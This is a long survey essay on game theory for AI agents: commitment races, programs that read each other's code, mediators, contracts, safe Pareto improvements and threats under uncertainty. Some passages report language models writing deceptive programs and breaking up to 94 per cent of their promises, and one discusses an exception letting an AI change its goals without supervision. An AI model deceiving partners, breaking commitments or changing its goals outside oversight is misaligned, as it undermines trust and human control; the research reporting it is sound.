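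Language models can influence each other's learning too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small models through repeated play. One model updated after every 20 rounds, while the other, called the shaper, updated only after every five of its partner's updates. The shaper learned to steer its partner toward the equilibrium that favored the shaper in Chicken, and toward cooperation in the stag hunt. As in Calcagno and colleagues' model, the agent that changed less often had the advantage, although here the shaper also learned from how its partner changed.

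### The race to commit

Agents that can choose when to commit have a reason to do so early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this incentive could lead even very capable AI systems into disaster. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it has learned about, because resisting would only make things worse. It also wants the other agent to give in to its own commitments, so it gains by committing before it learns what the other has done and before the other decides.

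"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order of events. An agent that commits on Tuesday can still win against one that committed on Monday if the Tuesday agent never heard about the earlier commitment and can no longer respond to it, and the Monday agent left itself room to give way. All agents would benefit from thinking longer and learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit before the others.

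Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early to punish anyone who tries to bully them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair split, but they can give different answers. Years later the systems meet, and each sees the other's demand as bullying. As with Clifton's agents that followed different standards of fairness, neither set out to exploit the other.

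Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. Serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, partly because people who give in or make threats get a reputation for it. But people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. Reputation may also matter less to a system that expects to meet few others as powerful as itself.

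One objection is that a commitment nobody knows about can't deter anyone. The payoffs in Chicken support this. If an agent secretly binds itself to insist and its opponent insists half the time, its expected payoff is 1.5, the same as it would get without binding itself. This weakens the case for secret commitments, but an agent could still commit now and reveal the commitment later, while its opponent is undecided.

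Agents could also refuse to reward commitments. If an agent is known to insist whatever its opponent has done, the opponent gets 0 by binding itself to insist and 1 by yielding, so it has no reason to bind itself. But if the opponent learns this only after binding itself, the two collide, and the agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by yielding. A policy of refusal is therefore a commitment too, and agents may race to adopt it.

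*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent system could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still held the much narrower view that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

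### Waiting, and closing the channel

An agent may be able to commit in stages instead of either committing fully or doing nothing. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, models this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who will bargain over a resource. Each eventually settles on a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the demands clash. Bargaining starts at time T, when each knows which program the other has committed to.

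Before T, each agent can commit to some constraints on its program, such as never accepting less than half, while leaving the rest of the program open. It can also prepare by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit. Finally, it can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, such as a server that both trust.

Opening a channel to learn of another agent's commitments lets an agent avoid clashing with a demand the other has already locked in, but it also gives the other a reason to lock one in. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob might lock in a high demand before then, expecting her to learn of it and adjust. If she closes her channel until she can commit, his demand can't influence her, so he has less reason to lock it in.

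This works only if Bob knows that the channel is closed. He may also close his own, and then both could commit without finding out that their demands are incompatible. Schelling noticed a related problem in bargaining by letter, where someone known to be unreachable has an advantage because news of the other side's commitment can't deter him from making his own. Bob may therefore be unable to tell whether Alice has closed her channel to gain time or to lock in a high demand.

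DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or predict each other's commitments accurately. The 40 per cent collision rate in the earlier Chicken example, by contrast, assumes that each agent knows how often the other binds itself. If each wrongly expects the other to wait, both bind themselves and always collide. DiGiovanni's model does assume that every commitment is fully credible, and it leaves out reputation and the choices of the agents' developers.

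In practice, someone else may control the channel through which agents make commitments. Blockchains, shared ledgers that no single party controls, can enforce commitments automatically through programs called smart contracts. But Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that the operators who order transactions can see them before they take effect. Operators have used this position to insert profitable transactions of their own just before or after other people's. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents that rely on such systems to compete for the first move, for example by flooding the network so that other agents' commitments don't get through.

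## Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other

Commitments can clash when each agent binds itself to one action whatever the other does. A conditional commitment takes effect only if the other agent has made a suitable commitment too. In Chicken, an agent could commit to yield to anyone who has made this same commitment and to insist against everyone else. Two such agents both yield and get 2 each. But each agent must be able to check the other's commitment. The agents could read each other's code, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign a contract that someone enforces.

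### Comparing code

Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 theory of program equilibrium covers agents that read each other's code. Each player submits a computer program, which reads the source code of the other player's program and then chooses an action for its player. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe the simplest program that achieves cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. In their version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program betrays, and the player who switched gets at most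 1. So neither gains by switching, even though they play only once.

The same idea works in the stag hunt, with a program that hunts stag if it meets a copy of itself and otherwise hunts hare. Two such programs earn 4 each, and an owner who switches to another program gets at most 2. Unlike an ordinary hunter, this program doesn't have to rely on trust, because it hunts stag only after checking that its partner's code will do the same. An owner who would otherwise have submitted "always hunt hare" loses nothing by submitting this program instead, unless the other player's program responds differently to the two.

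However, the two programs have to be identical, so the test fails if one developer renames a variable. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems, each with code specific to its own causes. In the stag hunt, a failed match leaves both players with the hare, which they might have chosen anyway. In Chicken, a failed match is much worse, because a program that yields only to copies of itself insists against everything else. If two developers both want to yield but write the program slightly differently, their programs will collide.

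### Running the other program, or proving what it will do

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how the other developer wrote it. It could run the other program and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 by making the program occasionally act without simulating the other program. In the stag hunt, such a program hunts stag immediately with a probability of 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that. When two of these programs meet, each layer of simulation has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 100 layers on average, and both programs always hunt stag. Against such a program, one that always hunts hare would get 3 one time in a hundred and 2 the rest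 of the time, for an average of 2.01 instead of the 4 it would get by hunting stag. The two programs can use different code, and even different probabilities of acting immediately.

Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended this approach in 2025 to games with more than two players and to a wider range of equilibria. They showed that programs that simulate one another need a shared source of random numbers to support all the equilibria that Tennenholtz's programs can.

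Other programs base their decision on a mathematical proof. FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues described in 2014, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains this using Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

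Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that the same logic can also lead to mutual betrayal. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will betray it seems more trusting than FairBot, but two copies of it betray each other. If there were a proof that both betray, each program would find it and betray, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, this means that such a proof exists. In the stag hunt, two agents that hunt stag only if they can prove that the other will do so both hunt stag. If they instead hunt stag unless they can prove that the other won't, both take the hare.

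No procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Programs that rely on proofs therefore work best with partners written to be easy to analyse.

### The choice of equilibrium returns

Readable programs make good outcomes possible, but they also support many others. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for them, much like the one for repeated games. In a single round of Chicken, programs that share a coin toss can support any pair of expected payoffs that gives each player at least 1 and totals no more than 4.

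Suppose one developer submits a program that tosses a shared coin to decide who yields, and insists against any program that won't accept the toss. Another developer submits a program that yields if the other is sure to yield too, and otherwise insists. Like the two fair plans for repeated Chicken, these programs work well with their own kind, but when they meet each other, both insist and get nothing, even though each has analyzed the other's code correctly.

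Oesterheld's method has the same problem in the battle of the sexes. Suppose each developer writes a program that picks its owner's favourite immediately 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Each simulation is about equally likely to end with A or B. Because the two programs run their simulations separately, they match only half the time, and each earns an average of 1, compared with 2 if their developers had agreed to let a coin toss decide.

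The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that letting agents read each other's code can also make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

### Language models as readers of code

Most AI agents today are neural networks, made up of millions or billions of numbers. Lin and colleagues point out that another agent can't make sense of these numbers by reading them. They propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which language models can interpret. They credit Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner with testing this idea first, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). The models in that study wrote some programs that cooperated and others that only maximised their own payoff or were deceptive.

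In Lin and colleagues' method, a language model reads the other player's program and rewrites its own to earn more against it. The model revises its program using payoffs from trial games and tests of whether the program runs. The method solved several small coordination games and a grid game in which agents have to work together to collect food.

A model that can interpret code can handle a renamed variable, though it may misread what a complicated program does. But rewriting one program to suit the other doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. In Chicken, if the first program never yields, the best reply is to yield, so whoever writes first has the advantage. A program's owner also has to prove that the published code will make the decision, because otherwise publishing it is only cheap talk.

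### Four ways to get selfish models to cooperate

Agents that trust a mediator can cooperate without reading each other's code. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their decisions to it, and will betray on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 if the other player also delegates and 1 if the other player betrays. Betraying without delegating earns 1 in both cases, so delegating never leaves a player worse off.

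A contract can instead change the payoffs. If a player who betrays a cooperator has to pay them 1.5, cooperating earns 2 against a cooperator and 1.5 against a betrayer, while betraying earns 1.5 against a cooperator and 1 against another betrayer. Once both players have signed, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares mediation and contracts with two better-known ways of sustaining cooperation. These are repeated play with the same partner, and reputation, where partners change every round but each player can see its new partner's record. The paper proves that all four can support cooperation in equilibrium, given a detailed enough history in the case of reputation. But the dilemmas it studies also have an equilibrium in which everyone betrays and rejects any contract, so the theory doesn't determine which arrangement would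 work best.

Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which a player gains by betraying or undercutting others. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff if everyone betrays and 100 per cent is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average, all models equally common | Average after successful models spread |
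|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, long chain of past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The right-hand column comes from a 1,000-step simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common. This competition for individual payoffs increased cooperation once an arrangement was in place, partly by removing weaker models that handled it badly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, for example, often failed to delegate to a good mediator.

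The ranking of repetition, mediation and contracts fits how much trust each requires. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with an 80 per cent chance of another round, a player does better with grim trigger than by always betraying only if it is at least 25 per cent sure that its partner is also using grim trigger. With the mediator described above, it doesn't need to trust its partner at all. Under a suitable contract, it does strictly better by cooperating. Reputation did worst, and the models made poor use of it, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

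Each model designed and proposed a mediator or contract, and the models voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as betrayal whatever the other player did. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models could recognise and accept it.

The average payoff can be high even when players' shares are unequal. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff, which is possible because contracts can transfer points between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice.

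Tewolde and colleagues also tried the stag hunt as a check. Without help, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt stag. All the arrangements solved this problem except contracts, which failed for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. A mediator that hunts stag only if both hunters delegate is much simpler, and it removes the risk of hunting stag alone.

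### Contracts that agents negotiate

When one side can do well without an agreement, a contract has to offer it something extra. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two agents crossing a 4 × 4 board of mostly red and blue squares. An agent pays a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. Apart from a few green chips, one agent starts with only red and the other with only blue. Each earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it has left.

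The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to pay. Six models, each playing a copy of itself, broke 32 per cent of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate contracts before moving. In the code-enforced version, another language model turned the agreement into a list of squares that each agent would pay for. Once both agents had accepted the list, software made the payments. This raised their combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. In the natural-language version, a judge model instead reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

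On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a code-enforced one, and 46 per cent with a natural-language one. Both types of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed 4 between them, so they still had to trade. Agents with natural-language contracts accepted only half as many further deals, and when they refused one, they nearly always said the contract meant they didn't need it.

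Both types of contract were binding, so the experiment compares two ways of recording an agreement and doesn't test whether enforcement matters. An explicit list may have helped agents notice which squares their contract left out. In a less predictable environment, a natural-language contract might do better because a judge could apply it to situations that nobody had listed.

On other boards, one agent could reach the goal alone while the other needed help. Code-enforced contracts raised the weaker agent's reward by 68 per cent but didn't significantly change the stronger agent's. The stronger agent therefore had little reason to sign, even though a fee could have made the deal worthwhile for both. When the contracts allowed agents to transfer points directly, only one side received any in 39 per cent of these unequal games. Stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured an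 average of 7.4 points more than they gave. (Most of the models played each board only once per type of contract, and never against a different model.)

### Who decides what the mediator wants

A mediator could also learn when to intervene. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to steer language models toward better equilibria in repeated games. The controller had no access to the models' internals, and its only reward was a measure of their overall welfare. It learned to intervene in games where the models coordinated poorly and to leave them alone where they already did well.

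In classic small games, the best version beat both never intervening and always intervening, and it matched average hand-written mediators without needing adjustment for each game. But its performance depended heavily on the players' prompts. It beat the best hand-written mediator in its most favorable conditions but did poorly when the prompts changed. A mediator that works with one group of agents may need retraining before it can be used with another.

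The choice of welfare measure matters as much as the training method. In the stag hunt, almost any reasonable measure favours stag. In the battle of the sexes, the total payoff is 4 whether both agents pick A or both pick B, so a mediator that maximises the total could choose the same agent's preferred option every time. In Chicken, a mediator that maximises the lower of the two payoffs would have both agents yield, while one that maximises the total could have either one or both yield, since the total is the same.

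Liu and colleagues also tested the controller on sellers competing on price, where it learned to stay passive when the firms regulated themselves. In such a market, a mediator that counted only sellers' profits would have an incentive to keep prices high. If the sellers hire the mediator, they may choose to have it ignore customers' interests. A vote among the players, like the one in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, can also neglect outsiders because they have no vote.

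### Improving a game without choosing its equilibrium

Choosing a mediator's aim or the terms of a contract usually means deciding who gets what. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that avoid this decision. Each player sends a trusted representative to play the game but can't predict which equilibrium the representatives will reach. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

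Their main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert that contains oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
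| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both will raise one. That leaves the four outcomes at the top left, which form a game much like Chicken. If both representatives demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3.

The countries can improve on this by limiting their representatives to two unarmed options, demanding and refraining. They also instruct the representatives to treat a clash of unarmed demands as worth −3 to each side, although it is really worth 1. The representatives now face the same payoffs as before, so they should play the same way. The table compares the countries' real payoffs.

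| What the representatives do | Original game | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions change only the result of a clash, and they improve it for both countries. If the representatives would have played the mixed equilibrium, each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, and war would have broken out one time in sixteen. In that case, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

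The countries don't have to agree on a fair division. Suppose each is confident that the other will back down, and so expects to get 2. No division of the desert gives both of them 2, so neither would accept a compromise. But both can accept the new instructions, because whichever country would have won still wins. Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, as in a program equilibrium. Otherwise, one could keep its army and get 5 while the other got −5.

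*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same test to an outsider's choice of which game others will play. In one example, the outsider can let two people play Chicken or give each a fixed sum. With this report's payoffs, giving each player 3 is a safe improvement, but giving each 2 isn't, because one of them might have won 3 by playing. A platform could use such comparisons to choose rules for software agents without predicting how they would coordinate.

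### Will the representatives play the same way?

The argument for the new instructions rests on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure, even if the options have different names.

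The assumption about names is doubtful for language models. Anand and colleagues' fund investors chose differently when their instructions no longer mentioned investment. A model might likewise demand more in a dispute without armies because the story sounds less dangerous, even if the payoffs are the same. Developers would have to test the assumption before relying on it.

It is also hard to prove that a representative treats a harmless clash as if it were a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, object that this can require looking deeply into how the representative makes decisions. They propose token games, in which the players write down moves that have no effect by themselves, reveal them together, and then do what they had agreed to do for that combination of moves. An observer can check afterwards whether both sides kept their word.

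In their example, two countries dispute part of a sea route. If both send their navies to claim that part, each gets −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 2. In the token game, these payoffs become −4, 5, 2 and 3.2, so every outcome is at least as good as before. Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, which preserves the structure of the game. To deliver payoffs of 5 and 2, the countries use a lottery between claims to the full route that neither would normally make. They get 8 and −1 with probability 2/3, and −1 and 8 otherwise.

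This report's version of Chicken has no unused options for the players to draw on. Letting them pay each other doesn't help either, because every outcome except a collision already has the maximum total of 4. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) suggests bringing in an outside investor. The players agree that if both insist in a token game, they will both yield in the real one and pay the investor the resulting 4. Both insist a quarter of the time in the mixed equilibrium, so the investor should be willing to pay up to 1 for the contract in advance. If the players split a payment of 1 equally, each one's expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 2.

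The investor profits if both players insist, so it must have no way to influence them. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising to insist. And they must not learn anything about each other from the price, which a third party can ensure by keeping the price secret until the game ends.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for safe improvements in 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Combining token games with payments between players made such improvements much more common than in earlier approaches. But it also made choosing among the improvements harder, since payments let players divide the gains in many ways.

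### Does each side have a reason to accept?

A player may refuse an agreement because of how others might respond, even if it would leave everyone better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses three such worries.

A player may fear that the other side will demand more once conflict does less harm. In the desert dispute, if the representatives cared about the real payoff of 1 from an unarmed clash, demanding would always be better than refraining. Both would demand, and a country that would have won 2 in the original game would get 1. DiGiovanni proposes that a player accept only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been had the player refused. The agenda calls this condition participation independence.

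A player may also worry that others will reject the agreement and bargain harder against anyone known to accept it. The player can respond by offering the less harmful outcome only to those who don't bargain harder, so that anyone who does loses the benefit. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this may fail if others react only to the fact that an agent uses safe improvements and ignore the conditions attached.

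Finally, the players may disagree about which improvement to adopt. An unarmed clash worth 1 to each country is better for both than war, but so is peacefully giving the desert to either one. The original problem of choosing an equilibrium could therefore return as a dispute about what should replace war.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In its model, each player's program follows its original plan unless the two plans lead to an inefficient outcome, meaning that another outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for neither. The programs then propose alternatives and switch if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to accept alternatives that give it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

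This guarantees each player 4 in the stag hunt, where hunting stag together is the only efficient outcome. In Chicken and the battle of the sexes, it guarantees only 1, which is what a player gets by conceding. Two agents that would otherwise collide no longer get nothing, but they may still not reach 2 each. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum.

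Their result assumes that players choose their programs independently and can verify how the other program would have responded to different ones. What happens is less clear if one side commits first, or if an agent changes its demands because it expects an agreement. For example, an agent might demand 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the other side accepts the agreement, but it might have demanded only 50 per cent had it known beforehand that the other side would refuse. This agent satisfies participation independence, but it still demands more because it expects a safer conflict. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the other side should accept such an agreement.

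Developers could also rule out safe improvements by accident. One kind relies on surrogate goals, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. An agent with a surrogate goal takes threats against something harmless as seriously as threats against its owner's real interests. Others then have a reason to threaten the harmless thing, and carrying out the threat does less damage. DiGiovanni points out that an AI system forbidden to change its values without human approval couldn't adopt such a goal if its overseers were unreachable, and suggests an exception for this case. But the exception would let a system change its goals without supervision, so developers would need to be confident that it couldn't use the exception for anything else.

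## Inferring what the other agent is able to do

When an agent turns down a sure payoff or binds itself to one action, an observer can learn from the move only if it knows what else the agent could have done. The earlier arguments assume this knowledge. Agents from different developers often won't have it, since one agent usually can't see what other offers its partner has or whether its partner can really bind itself.

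### An option that only one side can see

Take the earlier battle of the sexes with an outside option, where matching on A pays the two agents 3 and 1 and matching on B pays them 1 and 3. Now suppose the sure payoff is 2 for some first agents and 0 for the rest, and the second agent can't tell them apart. If nobody randomises, there are two equilibria:

| Equilibrium | First agents with a sure 2 | First agents with a sure 0 | Second agent after entry |
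|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants settle | Stay out and get 2 | Enter, pick B and get 1 | Picks B and gets 3 |
| Entrants insist | Enter, pick A and get 3 | Enter, pick A and get 3 | Picks A and gets 1 |

When agents that enter settle for a payoff of 1, an agent with a guaranteed payoff of 2 stays out, because it would get at most 1 by entering. An agent with no better option enters. The second agent is right to pick B, because every agent it meets picks B.

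If every first agent could get a sure 2 by staying out, forward induction would rule this outcome out, because entry would be unexpected and only a plan to pick A could explain it. Here entry is expected, because some first agents have no good alternative, and they are the ones who enter. This holds even if only one first agent in a million has the poor option. The second agent then rarely sees anyone enter, but it should still pick B when it does.

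But the outcome is easier to upset when few first agents have the poor option. The second agent should switch to A once it is more than 3/4 sure that an entrant will pick A. If 1 per cent of first agents have the poor option, it should switch once about 3 per cent of the others enter and pick A. If more than a quarter have the poor option, it should stay with B even if all the others enter and pick A.

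Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) proved a general result of this kind in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*. They call an equilibrium strict if each player would do worse by choosing anything else, and they asked which equilibria become strict when players have slight doubts about one another's payoffs. If a player may know something about another's payoffs that the other doesn't, every equilibrium in which no one randomises can become strict. If each player has extra information only about its own payoffs, as in the example above, fewer can, but the one in which the first agent takes the 2 is still among them. A possibility that seemed negligible can become the best explanation once someone makes an unexpected move. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore advise caution about rejecting an equilibrium as unreasonable unless one is completely sure of the payoffs.

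*Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) shows that forward-induction reasoning still works under small doubts about what players believe, but stops narrowing down the outcomes if every strategy would be rational for some possible payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, a second agent that is certain the option is worth between 1 and 3 can still infer A from entry without knowing the exact value. It can no longer make that inference once it has to allow for options worth less than 1.

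### Forgetting whether the other had a choice

An agent could also gain by making itself unable to draw the inference. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun describe a company that can enter a market with one incumbent. If the company stays out, it gets 2 and the incumbent gets 4. If it enters, each firm picks either the main segment or a less profitable niche, and both earn nothing if they pick the same one. Entering is worthwhile only if the company expects to win the main segment, so an incumbent that sees it enter should choose the niche.

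Schlegel and Sun then add a second situation, in which the competitor was in the market all along and never had a choice. They give the incumbent an imaginary pill that erases its memory of which situation it is in. If the situation without a choice is likely enough, there is an equilibrium in which the incumbent keeps the main segment, existing competitors accept the niche and potential entrants stay out. The threshold of a quarter from the previous example applies here too, if we use the payoffs of the battle of the sexes. An incumbent that has forgotten should hold its ground if more than a quarter of its competitors had no choice and will settle, even if all the others entered to win the main segment. (The paper's diagram gives the pill to the entrant instead.)

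The incumbent benefits only if potential entrants know that it has forgotten. People can't prove that they have forgotten something, but software might be able to. Some processors have a sealed area that can prove to outsiders which program is running inside it, and that program could be one that deletes the record. *Conditional Recall* cites tests in which this protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent, but it also lists several known attacks on such systems.

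### What a choice reveals

A choice reveals an agent's preferences only among the options it had. Young children grasp this to some extent but can lose sight of it. In *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2022) showed 133 children aged 5 to 12 a girl who had to pick a toy when only one was within reach or only one was available. Some children had first watched two other girls choose freely between two toys, while the rest had seen only constrained choices.

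Children who had seen free choices were much more likely to mention the constraint when they explained the girl's choice. When the other toy was on a high shelf, they were also less likely to conclude that she preferred the toy she took. Amemiya and colleagues suggest that people overlook constraints that never vary.

A learning agent could develop the same blind spot. If all its training partners were guaranteed 2 for staying out, it would have no reason to learn that entry means something different when a partner would get nothing by staying out. The agent could correct this by watching what entrants do next. An entrant that picks B expecting to match must have given up less than 1. The agent learns this too late to use it in the same game, but can use it to judge the next entrant from the same population.

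### Different pictures of the game

So far the second agent has known that the first might have a good outside option, but the second agent might never have thought of that option. Clifton points to research on hypergames, which are models of conflict in which players may understand the game differently. In the related literature on unawareness, a player may not have conceived of some action or possibility. Unlike an uncertain player, who assigns a probability to such a possibility, an unaware player doesn't know that anything is missing.

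*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) gives the example of a manager who can delegate a job or do it alone. The manager knows of two things the worker might do, and delegating is better in either case. But the worker has a third option, which gives the worker a payoff of 10 and the manager 0. The manager delegates, the worker takes the third option, and the manager, now aware of it, does the job alone from then on. Both players acted rationally in the first round, but they can't keep playing that way because the first round changed the manager's understanding of the game. Schipper distinguishes this kind of discovery, which adds possibilities, from learning, which rules them out.

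Unawareness also blocks forward induction, but the first agent may be able to restore it. In another of Schipper's examples, two players play the battle of the sexes twice, and the second player doesn't know that the first can take a sure 2 instead. Turning down the 2 would usually be a signal, but if the first player enters right away, the second sees nothing unusual and can't infer anything. So the first player takes the 2 in the first round, which reveals the option. When it enters in the second round, the second player understands what it gave up and picks A. With the payoffs above, the first player gets 2 and then 3.

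The example assumes that the second player immediately understands the option it discovers and then reasons by forward induction, but the experiments described earlier showed that people often don't reason this way.

An unaware player also can't draw conclusions from what its partner withheld. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023) compares two versions of a game in which one player's first move determines whether the other can use a certain action. In the ordinary version, a player without the action can see that its partner could have made it available, and can draw conclusions from that. In the version with unawareness, the player doesn't know the action exists, so it can't make this inference.

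*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) models players who know that an opponent may have moves they can't think of. For example, a country may suspect that its enemy has a secret technology. A cautious agent could assign some probability to such moves, but it would have to guess how much damage they could do, and it couldn't work out when the opponent would use them.

### Can it carry out the threat?

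An agent may know every action its partner could take and still not know whether the partner can bind itself to one of them. Clifton uses this uncertainty to illustrate the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before seeing the relevant evidence. In standard game theory, players with private information have a common prior about it, but separately built agents may not.

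In the example, an agent called Threatener demands resources from another called Target and threatens serious harm if Target refuses. Some Threateners can bind themselves to carry out the threat and others are bluffing. Both kinds make the same threat, so hearing it doesn't help Target tell them apart.

Suppose Target loses L if it gives in and D if Threatener carries out the threat, while refusing a bluffer costs nothing. If Target thinks there is a probability p that Threatener can bind itself, refusing costs it pD on average. Target therefore gives in if p is above L/D. Threatener doesn't know p and has to rely on an estimate, q. If it can bind itself, it does so when q is above L/D, because it then expects Target to give in. Disaster follows when

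q > L/D > p.

Suppose giving in would cost Target 20 and the threatened harm would cost it 100, so that L/D is 20 per cent. For a Threatener that can bind itself, the results are:

| Threatener's estimate (q) | Target's actual belief (p) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Threatener binds itself, Target gives in and loses 20 |
| 10% | 10% | Threatener doesn't bind itself, Target loses nothing |
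| 10% | 30% | Threatener doesn't bind itself, though Target would have given in |
| 30% | 10% | Threatener binds itself, Target refuses and loses 100 |

In the last row, Target compares a certain loss of 20 with an expected loss of 10 and refuses. Threatener expected Target to compare 20 with 30. Both reasoned correctly from their own numbers but reached the outcome both like least.

If the agents share a prior and know that they do, q equals p and Threatener never has to carry out the threat. The shared prior doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold, but it determines who benefits. Threatener wants it above 20 per cent and Target wants it below, so developers who negotiate a common prior are also negotiating over who gives way.

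Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their agents should form such beliefs in the most dangerous encounters. They might choose a measure of how well a belief fits the evidence both agents have seen, and have both agents adopt the belief that fits best. Averaging the agents' own reports would be less reliable, because Target would understate how seriously it takes the threat.

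Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that talk of priors and equilibria added little, and in the comments preferred to say simply that each agent doesn't know who its partner is. Shah worried that the formal framing would encourage solutions that work only for ideally rational agents, and argued that developers who could agree on all this might as well build one agent together. Shah also said that outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows its partner well.

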